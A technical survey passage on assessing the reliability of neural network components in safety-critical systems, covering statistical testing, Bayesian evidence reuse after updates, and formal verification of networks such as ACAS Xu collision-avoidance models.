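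P(missed sign) = the sum, for k = 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images are misses. The sum reaches 0.0002 when m is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin by requiring m to be at most 0.1, where the sum is 0.00005.

An earlier study of the same system used a rougher formula, the Poisson distribution. The study allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required only 5 detections. By Pai's formula, a system with those values would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

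Requiring fewer detections makes missed signs rarer but false alerts more likely. Pai's calculation leaves out false alerts, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

Aviation engineers normally set numerical limits like these only for hardware. Pai can extend them to a frozen network, even though its errors are repeatable, because chance determines which inputs it receives. The network's failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong.

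### Errors per image and errors per encounter

By this calculation, a network that misses 10% of images misses only 0.005% of signs. But the 12 images show the same sign from slightly different distances, so whatever hides it in one image probably hides it in the next.

Suppose low sun shines on 1% of signs. The network misses 90% of the images of those signs and about 9.2% of the images of other signs. Its average miss rate is still about 10%, so it meets the requirement for single images. But it almost never confirms a sunlit sign, so it misses about 1% of all signs, which is 50 times the limit.

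Pai recognises that the images are not independent. The formula is for setting requirements, which testers must then check on real sequences of images. This defence works only if the tests include the original limit of 0.0002 for whole encounters, because the network in the sunlight example would pass a test that counted individual images.

Counting images can also make a test look larger than it is. Pai calculates that estimating the miss rate to within 0.012, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error, takes 26,393 independent samples. The formula is n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²), where ε is the tolerance and δ the chance of exceeding it. A team could collect that many images from about 2,200 signs, but images of the same sign are not independent samples.

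### How many failure-free tests are enough

A test of whole encounters is simpler to analyse. If a component fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, the chance that it handles n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that a component at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

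For small p, this is about 3 ÷ p.

| Requirement | Limit on p | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Heater's cut-off, with 0.1 demands a year | 0.002 | 1,497 |
| Heater's cut-off, with one demand a year | 0.0002 | 14,978 |
| Warning system, per taxi operation with a sign | 0.0002 | 14,978 |
| Heater's network and tuner, per heating cycle | 1 in 73,000 | about 219,000 |

A single heater would take about 15,000 years to overheat naturally 1,497 times, but a test rig that overheats the water on purpose every ten minutes can produce that many overheatings in ten days.

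The 95% describes the test, not the chance that this particular cut-off meets the limit. That chance also depends on how good the cut-off was likely to be before testing.

A component must be much better than the limit to pass reliably. A cut-off with a true PFD of 0.0002 is ten times better than required, yet it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 1,497 demands. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 2,370 demands.

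*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends this kind of testing at SIL 4, while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. For a PFD of 0.00001, the strict end of SIL 4, the formula gives about 300,000 demands.

### What the count assumes

**The test demands must resemble the real ones.** Suppose that 20% of real overheatings follow the opening of a second tap, and that the cut-off misses 5% of these. Its PFD is then at least 0.01, five times the limit. If the test rig always heats the water slowly, the cut-off could still pass all 1,497 tests.

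**The calculation assumes that the demands are independent.** A team could run 150 scenarios ten times each and report 1,500 successes, but a frozen network gives the same answer to identical inputs, so the repeats give no new evidence about it. With 150 tests, the team can claim only that p is below about 0.02. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence had a large effect on the conclusion.

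**The component stays the same.** Every one of the 1,497 demands must test the version that customers will use.

The testers must also be able to recognise a failure. This is easy for the heater but much harder for a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that testers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, and that the reconstruction depends on a model.

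The same paper shows that logs with too little detail can lead assessors to dangerously overestimate how reliable software is, even when they try to use the logs cautiously. In its example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are false alarms and two are missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four errors" would not show how many were dangerous.

### Weighting errors by how often they matter

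The operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build it into a method for estimating how often a classifier is wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate:

λ = the sum, over all cells, of (probability that the next input falls in the cell) × (share of the cell that the network gets wrong)

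The result, λ, is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input. Three large cells are enough to show how this works for a cut-off that uses a learned component:

| Cause of overheating | Share of demands | Chance of a miss | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Low inflow | 9% | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Second tap | 1% | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

The total is 0.00068, well within the limit of 0.002. If second taps caused 5% of overheatings and slow drift 86%, the total would be about 0.0027, even with the cut-off unchanged. The heater's tuner could shift the mix of demands by choosing gains that cope well with slow drift and badly with sudden drops in flow. The safety case for the cut-off therefore has to state the mix of demands assumed in its tests.

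Dong and colleagues use far smaller cells and follow four steps:

1. They make each cell smaller than the shortest distance between two known inputs of different classes, so that one correct answer should apply to the whole cell.
2. They estimate from operational data how likely an input is to fall in each cell.
3. They try random inputs from each cell and count the errors.
4. They combine the results and calculate the statistical uncertainty.

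In the main example, a network classifies points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The estimate of λ, which weights each cell by how often points occur there, is 0.0049, while a plain average over the cells gives 0.0030. The weighted estimate is higher because points are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its errors.

On ordinary test data, however, the same network was wrong 1.8% of the time, more than three times the estimate. If the test points follow the operational profile, both figures estimate the same probability and should be close. The gap may come partly from how the method treats cells that contain no data. It takes a vote among the network's own answers and treats the winner as correct, so if the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption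 would fail in regions where the network performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label those regions.

Images have too many possible cells to check them all. For a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and oil barrels, Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the profile from those, and tested a random sample of cells. The estimated reliability improved when they also trained the network on images altered to fool it. On a real ground vehicle that reads traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The results suggested that this training could make the detector less reliable overall, which a developer would miss by measuring only resistance to altered images.

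The method rests on seven assumptions, including that the collected data match real use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify. The calculated uncertainty does not account for the possibility that either assumption is false, so an assessor should not treat the method's narrow margins as the total uncertainty.

### A statistical certificate

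Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way for regulators to use such estimates that separates deciding what risk is acceptable from measuring it. A public authority first decides what failure probability is acceptable and which inputs the system must handle. Testers then calculate whether the system meets that limit, without needing access to its weights.

The measurement uses an existing tool called RoMA, which makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest overall. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of one class and adds a margin of error.

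Testers can use the curve to estimate how often failures occur even when they are too rare to appear in the sample, which they cannot do by counting. But the estimate depends on the shape of the curve far from most of the data. Levy and Perl say the scores do not always follow a normal curve, for example when a language model reads text with typing errors.

They also report a comparison with exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours, and RoMA's results were within 1% of the exact ones. If 1% means one percentage point, the error could be five times the heater's limit of 0.002, so a developer would need to know how accurate RoMA is for rare failures.

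The certificate covers only inputs that the network classifies correctly before they are altered, so testers have to count the network's ordinary errors separately. gRoMA's margin of error comes from the same inequality that Pai uses, which requires many inputs when probabilities are small. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.001 would take about 1.8 million inputs, whereas about 3,000 failure-free demands are enough to show that p is below 0.001.

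### What an update does to the count

A manufacturer might retrain the small network in a cut-off when the cut-off has handled 1,400 of its 1,497 demands. Strictly, the count for the new version would then start from zero, because the 1,400 successes belong to the old network.

Starting again on a test rig takes another ten days, but evidence from homes is much harder to replace. A fleet of 100,000 heaters, each with 0.1 demands a year, produces about 830 demands a month. A manufacturer that retrained every month would never reach 1,497 demands for any version. With online learning, the count would restart every time the weights changed.

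The manufacturer could replay recorded demands to the new network, provided it had kept them out of the training data. If developers trained the new network on the old one's failures, its success on those demands is weak evidence of how it will handle others.

### Carrying evidence to a replacement

Discarding all the evidence about the old version seems wasteful when the new one is probably better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, calculate how much of that evidence an assessor can keep.

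Bayesian inference starts with what the assessor believes before the tests (the prior) and updates it with the results. An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible value of the probability of failure on demand (PFD). In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the worst result among those that fit these beliefs.

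For a replacement that does the same job in the same surroundings, the assessor supplies:

- a limit on the old version's PFD, with a level of confidence in it;
- a level of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one;
- a number of independent, representative tests that the new version has passed without failure.

In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old version's PFD is at most 0.001. The table gives the worst-case expected PFD of the new version. The columns show how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

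| Failure-free tests of the new version | 90% confident | 99% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

With no tests and 90% confidence, the calculation must include an 11% chance that the new version fails every time. Ten successful tests rule out that case. By the same formula, about 50 successful tests would bring the expected PFD below the heater's limit of 0.002.

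That is far fewer than 1,497, but the two results support different claims. The expected PFD is an average over all the values the assessor considers possible, so it can be below 0.002 even when there is a real chance that the true PFD is higher. The 50 tests are also enough only if the assessor can justify both levels of confidence.

The result never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new version passes. The stated beliefs are consistent with both versions having a PFD of exactly 0.001. A developer therefore cannot use these beliefs alone to show that an update meets a stricter target than the old version did.

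Littlewood and colleagues show that the floor disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the old version having no faults. With a 50% chance of no faults, 90% confidence in the update and 10,000 successes, the worst-case expected PFD is 0.000037. Assuming some chance of no faults may be reasonable for a short, thoroughly analysed program, but it is hard to defend for a neural network, which almost always gets some inputs wrong.

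Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old version's complete prior for the new version is optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be no worse, although an assessor might think it cautious. In one of their examples, this method gives an expected PFD of about 0.000083 after 10,000 successes, while the worst-case expected PFD is 0.000138. The method is optimistic because the new version may be better than the old one only where the old one was bad, and the tests then give less reason to expect a very low PFD.

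Evidence from an earlier version of a system can also be worth very little. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a self-driving car whose first version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. All those miles count towards the second version if the assessor is certain that it is safer, but if the assessor is only 80% confident, the second version needs 69 million miles of its own to support the same claim.

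The hardest number to justify is therefore the confidence that the update made nothing worse. For conventional software, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor could draw on how often bug fixes succeed, or on the fact that the new version only adds safety checks to the old one. Retraining provides less evidence of this kind because it can change every weight. A network that learns to handle the second tap may become worse at low inflow. The developer can run both versions on the same fresh demands and count the cases that only the new one gets wrong, but detecting rare mistakes would again require a large test.

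The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In that example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is at least as safe.

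The belief that new operating conditions are no more demanding than the old ones can be badly wrong. Littlewood and colleagues recall that engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5 on this assumption, which turned out to be false.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. If a developer is 99% confident that each update did not degrade the component, and the doubts are independent, the chance that none of 70 updates degraded it is slightly below half. Comparing each version only with the one before would let small losses add up unnoticed. The developer can avoid this by keeping one thoroughly tested version as a fixed reference and comparing every later version with it.

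## Proving properties of a fixed neural network

Testing tries a sample of inputs, and the results extend to other inputs only if the sample is representative. Formal verification proves that no input in a whole set can make the network break a stated rule. The proof applies to one set of weights, which the developer must be able to read. If the heater's network takes the flow rate as an input, a proof over every flow rate also covers the second tap, even if nobody thought of it.

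### The problem and a small example

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, define a verification query by a network f, a set P of inputs and a set Q of forbidden outputs. The property holds if:

for every x in P, f(x) is not in Q

An input in P whose output lies in Q is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. For the heater, P might contain every combination of sensor readings in the operational domain with the outflow at 88 °C or above, and Q every power setting above zero. A proof would show that the network cuts the power for all of these readings.

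The following network is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1.

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

Bound propagation starts from the range of the inputs and computes the range of each layer's values in turn. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation allows h1 and h2 to both be 1 at once.

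Branching splits the problem into cases. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 is 0 and y equals x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, h1 is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

A verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Halving both ranges gives four squares. In the two squares where both inputs are at most 0.5 or both are at least 0.5, each neuron is at most 0.5. In the other two, one neuron is always 0 and the other is at most 1. Interval bounds then prove that y is at most 1 in every square.

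Better bounds can avoid the need to branch. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1) ÷ 2. Using this line for both neurons gives:

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1) ÷ 2 + (x2 − x1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1

Unlike intervals, the linear bounds record how each neuron depends on the inputs, so the inputs cancel. Many of the fastest verifiers combine such bounds with branching.

Other verifiers use a general-purpose solver. The developer gives the solver the input ranges, the equations for h1, h2 and y, and the condition y > 1.5, and the solver searches for values that satisfy them all. If the solver shows that there are none, the property holds. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches by combining logical case analysis with arithmetic. A mixed-integer programming solver gives each ReLU an extra variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

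### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, since they cannot settle whether y ≤ 1.5. Branching on the neurons can make a verifier complete. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is linear, and a solver can find the exact maximum of a linear function.

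The number of cases can be very large. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Elboher and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, and that solvers may need time exponential in the number of neurons. No known method avoids this in the worst case. Most queries are easier because bounds show that many neurons stay on, or stay off, for every input in the set, so the solver doesn't need to branch on them.

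### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Much of the early work concerned ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises an aircraft when to turn, using a table that scores every possible advisory in each situation. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that this table exceeds 2 GB even after engineers shrank it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table. They needed a way to check these networks, because an imperfect reproduction could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

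Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first SMT solver designed for neural networks. The Reluplex paper tests it on ten properties of 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. One property is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 queries. Some queries took seconds, others days, and a few never finished.

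The same queries are now a standard benchmark. In the 2026 edition of an annual competition, three verifiers settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner settled many of them in about 2 seconds each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The counterexamples are also useful because each gives the developer a specific encounter to correct. The heater's controller could easily be as small as these networks, so verifying it should be feasible.

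### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the competition's main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately basic verifier, which looks for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property using bounds without branching, settled 46%.

The 94% is not an estimate for networks in general, because researchers chose the queries and set the time limits. α,β-CROWN's results on individual benchmarks varied widely:

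| Task | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 15 minutes on average | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifying images, convolutional network | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying images, transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
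| Classifying images, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the network's size. Every query on the largest network ended in a proof, but some of those queries allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their queries timed out, partly because transformers contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are nearly all +1 or −1.

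Verifiers can sometimes solve even worst-case problems. One benchmark converts logic puzzles with up to 100 variables into networks, using the kind of construction that proves verification is NP-hard. Four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles.

### Safety Nets: checking every entry

If a network has a finite list of possible inputs, a developer can check them all. Christensen and colleagues did this for HCAS and VCAS, which are simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. HCAS advises on turning, and VCAS advises on climbing or descending.

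| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 9, each with 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
| Situations checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Networks agree with the original table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size, with corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

A Safety Net combines a network with a stored list of the correct advisory for every situation that the network got wrong, about 7,500 for HCAS and 814,000 for VCAS. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. The combination agrees with the original table in every listed situation. A worse network would lengthen the list without making the advice less accurate.

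The guarantee covers only the listed situations. Real encounters fall between them, so the system rounds each encounter to the nearest listed situation. HCAS has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and the system may act on a bearing that is wrong by up to 4.5°. An earlier Safety Net from 2021 used verifiers to prove agreement over continuous regions between the grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach.

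Christensen and colleagues also caution that the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion situations per network, so a production version would be much larger. "Correct" here means matching the original table, so a correct network repeats any bad advice in the table. The heater's developer has no table of correct power settings, so they can't use this method unless somebody computes one first.

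### Proving that fog will not steer a car off the road

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried verification on networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands. They trained four networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, two for a simulated highway and two for a simulated arterial road. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The car drove at 20 mph and had 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane.

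The researchers captured a clear image and a foggy image from the same position and blended them:

image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), for s between 0 and 1

The verifier then has one unknown number per position instead of thousands of unknown pixels. Ghalan and colleagues cut the range of s into 16 pieces, bounded the steering on each piece, and took the worst result.

The analysis compared the network's steering in fog with its steering in clear conditions and averaged the difference along the route. The property was that this average is no more than 1.2% of full steering, or about 0.84°, even if the fog's strength varies from one position to the next. A constant error of that size would use up the car's margin in 1.85 seconds. Each case took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

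The property is trivially true in clear conditions. Of the other 12 cases, Ghalan and colleagues proved it in 5: 4 of 6 on the highway and 1 of 6 on the arterial road. In simulation, the car stayed in its lane in all five, although in the arterial case its remaining margin was zero to the nearest hundredth of a foot.

In five of the other seven cases, the car left its lane. In the remaining two it drove well, but the researchers found patterns of fog or darkness that varied along the road and pushed the average past the limit. The property was false in those two cases, so even a better verifier could not have proved it.

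Two of the failures cast doubt on the property itself. On the arterial road, the network trained in clear conditions steered the car out of its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. Yet with these conditions at full strength, its average steering error was only 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues explain the failures by noting that the average did exceed the limit at intermediate strengths. But the fog and low sun were at full strength when the car left its lane, so an average error within the limit was not enough to keep the car in its lane.

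Averaging may be the reason. The arterial route has 133 positions, 1.6 seconds apart. An error of ten times the limit at one position would raise the average by only 7.5% of the limit, yet without correction it could move the car about 5 metres sideways before the next position. The researchers had first tried limiting the worst single error, but that limit rejected networks that drove well. A limit on the average over a few seconds might work better than either of these limits.

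### Where a proof enters the safety case

In a safety case, a proof is a solution under one goal. For the heater, that goal might be "For every reading in the stated ranges with the outflow at 88 °C or above, the network commands zero power." The verification software establishes one of the argument's premises, whereas Rushby used a machine to check the argument's logic. Ghalan and colleagues also describe verification as one part of a safety case, not a substitute for it.

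The higher goal, that the controller does not overheat the water, follows only with further assumptions. Each needs its own evidence:

| Assumption | Possible support |
|---|---|
| The sensor reads within 1 °C of the true outflow temperature | Calibration records and a second sensor |
| Every reading lies in the ranges that the proof covers | A check that cuts the power if a reading falls outside them |
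| The heater runs the verified network, with nearly the same arithmetic | A checksum on the weights and a bound on rounding errors |
| Cutting the power at 88 °C is early enough | Tests on real tanks, including sudden drops in flow |
| The verifier's answer is right | An independent check of the proof |

In this example, the fourth assumption is probably the hardest to justify. Suppose the flow halves just as the outflow reaches 88 °C, and the hot element then warms the water by another 3 °C. The network's output satisfies the proved rule, but the outflow still reaches 91 °C.

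### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

A rule about the heater is easy to state because the heater's inputs are temperatures and flow rates. A car's camera produces pixels, and nobody has a formula that separates the pixel patterns showing a pedestrian from those that do not. Without such a formula, a developer cannot define the set P for the rule "detect every pedestrian".

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take a photograph with a known label and prove that the network gives the same answer as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, often 1 or 2 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look almost exactly like the original, so a proof for a photograph of a pedestrian does not cover the same pedestrian in a different coat.

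Robustness also differs from accuracy. The two transformers in the competition classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly, and a network can provably give the same wrong answer under every allowed change. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but Ladner and colleagues' figures show that accuracy can drop a lot when larger changes are allowed. One network, trained for changes of up to 2 steps, was right on 83.5% of images and provably robust on 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

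Allowing larger pixel changes does not solve the problem. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set wide enough to include a night-time version of a photograph also includes images that no camera could produce. A network may fail on those images without being dangerous on the road.

Their blended images avoid this by describing fog with a single number, but the network must respond to these images as it would to realistic fog. They first tried a standard fog formula, which produced images that resembled the simulator's fog fairly closely, but the network reacted far more strongly to them. They could not apply the method to rain because the simulated drops fall at random.

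The taxiing-aircraft benchmark avoids the problem in another way, by joining the steering network to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the scene. A developer can then state the rule in terms of position and heading. The proof applies to real images only as far as the generated images resemble them, which somebody has to show by testing.

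### Outside the proved set

A proof does not cover inputs outside P. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard for the full system covers speeds up to 600 knots. The heater can check that each reading is within range and cut the power if it is not, but a car has no equally simple way to check whether a camera image is in P.

Most proofs also leave out the physical system around the network. The ACAS Xu properties concern one advisory at a time, but showing that the aircraft miss each other requires a model of how they respond over the following seconds. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier work that proved this kind of property for HCAS and VCAS.

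Such proofs depend on the model of the physical system. In one competition benchmark, verifiers had to prove that a controller keeps a small quadrotor stable. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 queries, 68 of them by proof. But the benchmark models the quadrotor with a neural network, which its designers trained to imitate the equations of flight because a network is easier to verify. A developer relying on those proofs would have to bound how far the network's behavior differs from the real aircraft's. For the heater, the equivalent would be a model of the tank that includes the element's stored heat and the layers of hot and cold water.

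### Floating-point arithmetic

Most proofs treat the weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so a network can give slightly different outputs for identical inputs.

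*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the installed network therefore differs mathematically from the verified one. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, since the installed network still rounds. The paper's main concern is that a saboteur could design a network that passes verification but misbehaves on particular hardware. This would matter to the heater's manufacturer if it bought the network from another company.

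A safety margin can be enough to cover accidental rounding errors. In the small example, the proof shows that y is at most 1, and the limit is 1.5. No plausible rounding error in such a short calculation could reach the 0.5 between them. A larger network can amplify small errors from layer to layer, so its developer would have to bound that growth. Running the network on a fixed processor and software also helps, as does verifying the weights at the precision the product uses.

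The competition's organisers met the same problem when judging counterexamples. They now run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample breaks the rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that produced it still gets its points, but the organisers do not count it as evidence against another verifier's proof. They acknowledge that the answer in such borderline cases can depend on how the computer does the calculation.

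### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, yet 8 of the 13 verifiers had at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had 1 such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new verifier called Agate had 955. Agate's developer traced many of its failures to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples.

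A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which a developer can expose by running the network once. On the transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody found a counterexample to any of them, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so a developer would need more evidence before relying on the 77 extra proofs.

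Running several verifiers and comparing their answers would catch some errors, but the verifiers may share code. The basic verifier in the competition uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could make both return the same wrong answer.

Another response is to verify the verifier. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* for the part of the verifier VERAPAK that splits a set of inputs into smaller boxes. They modelled the splitting algorithm in Dafny, a language whose tools check proofs about programs, and proved that it always finishes, that the boxes together cover the original set and that no two overlap. If a box were missing, the verifier could report a proof without having examined every input.

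Their proof assumes that a sorting function from NumPy, a widely used numerical library, works correctly, and that the solvers plugged into VERAPAK are sound. It also uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK runs in Python with rounding. For example, if the published algorithm cuts the range from 0 to 1 into ten pieces using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the sixth piece ends at 0.6 and the seventh begins at 0.6000000000000001. The gap is probably harmless, because it contains no number that the computer can represent at that precision, but the theorem that the pieces cover everything is not strictly true of the running program. Davis and colleagues use automatically generated tests to look for such differences between the proof and the program.

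A verifier can instead produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program checks. For the small network, the proof would be a tree with two branches, one for x1 ≥ x2 and one for x2 > x1. In the first branch, the checker can confirm that y cannot exceed 1.5 using only the facts that h2 is 0, x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 0. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the branches. A version of the verifier Marabou produces proofs of this kind, and Davis and colleagues describe a checker for them that has itself been proved correct.

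The difficulty is that the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues propose shrinking it by merging neurons with similar output ranges, which produces a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. One part of the proof then shows that the smaller network obeys the rule, and the other shows that the original network obeys any such rule that the smaller one does. They had not yet tested how much this saves.

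Proof checking would also help with verifiers that no person wrote line by line. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, using the AI coding tool Claude Code for two months. It settled 3,108 queries, and the organisers found no wrong answers, but an assessor with an independently checked proof would not need to rely on that record. The organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every verifier.

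## Proving safety when the weights can change

A proof covers only one set of weights, so it no longer applies once the heater's network has learned something new. The developer can deal with this in three ways:

- prove the rule for a whole set of weights, and stop the learning from leaving that set;
- prove that the learning rule and the heater together keep errors within bounds;
- prove the rule again after each change, reusing parts of the old proof to save time.

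### One proof for many weights

The small network from the previous section has two neurons, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), with inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose that learning can now change the output weights w1 and w2, so that:

y = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2

The developer allows each weight to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. As before, one neuron is always 0 and the other is at most 1. This proves that y is at most 1.5 for every permitted pair of weights, so the proof covers infinitely many adaptation options.

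The software has to enforce the limits. If a learning step would raise w1 to 1.7, the software sets it to 1.5 instead. The safety case then depends on this check, which is a few lines of ordinary code, rather than on how the network learns. The limits also restrict what the network can learn. If a worn heating element needed a w1 of 2, the heater could not adapt.

The proof becomes harder when the first layer can change too. Suppose each 1 multiplying an input can vary between 0.9 and 1.1. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, h1 can now reach 1.1 and y can reach 1.65, which breaks the rule. The developer would have to lower the upper limit on w1 and w2 to about 1.36. Every changeable weight adds an unknown for the verifier. A collision-avoidance network like those in the previous section has only five inputs but about 13,000 parameters.

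Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, give a formula for the case where only the last layer changes. A proof remains valid if the total change in the weights, measured as a straight-line distance, is at most:

(margin in the old proof) ÷ (size of the rule's coefficients × largest possible size of the last layer's input)

For the small network with both weights at 1, y is at most 1 and the limit is 1.5, so the margin is 0.5. The other two quantities are both 1, which means the weights can move a distance of up to 0.5 in any direction. The formula is stricter than necessary, because it excludes the pair (1.5, 1.5), which the direct proof showed to be safe. It becomes more restrictive in larger networks. If 50 neurons feed the last layer and each can reach 10, the same margin allows a distance of only about 0.007.

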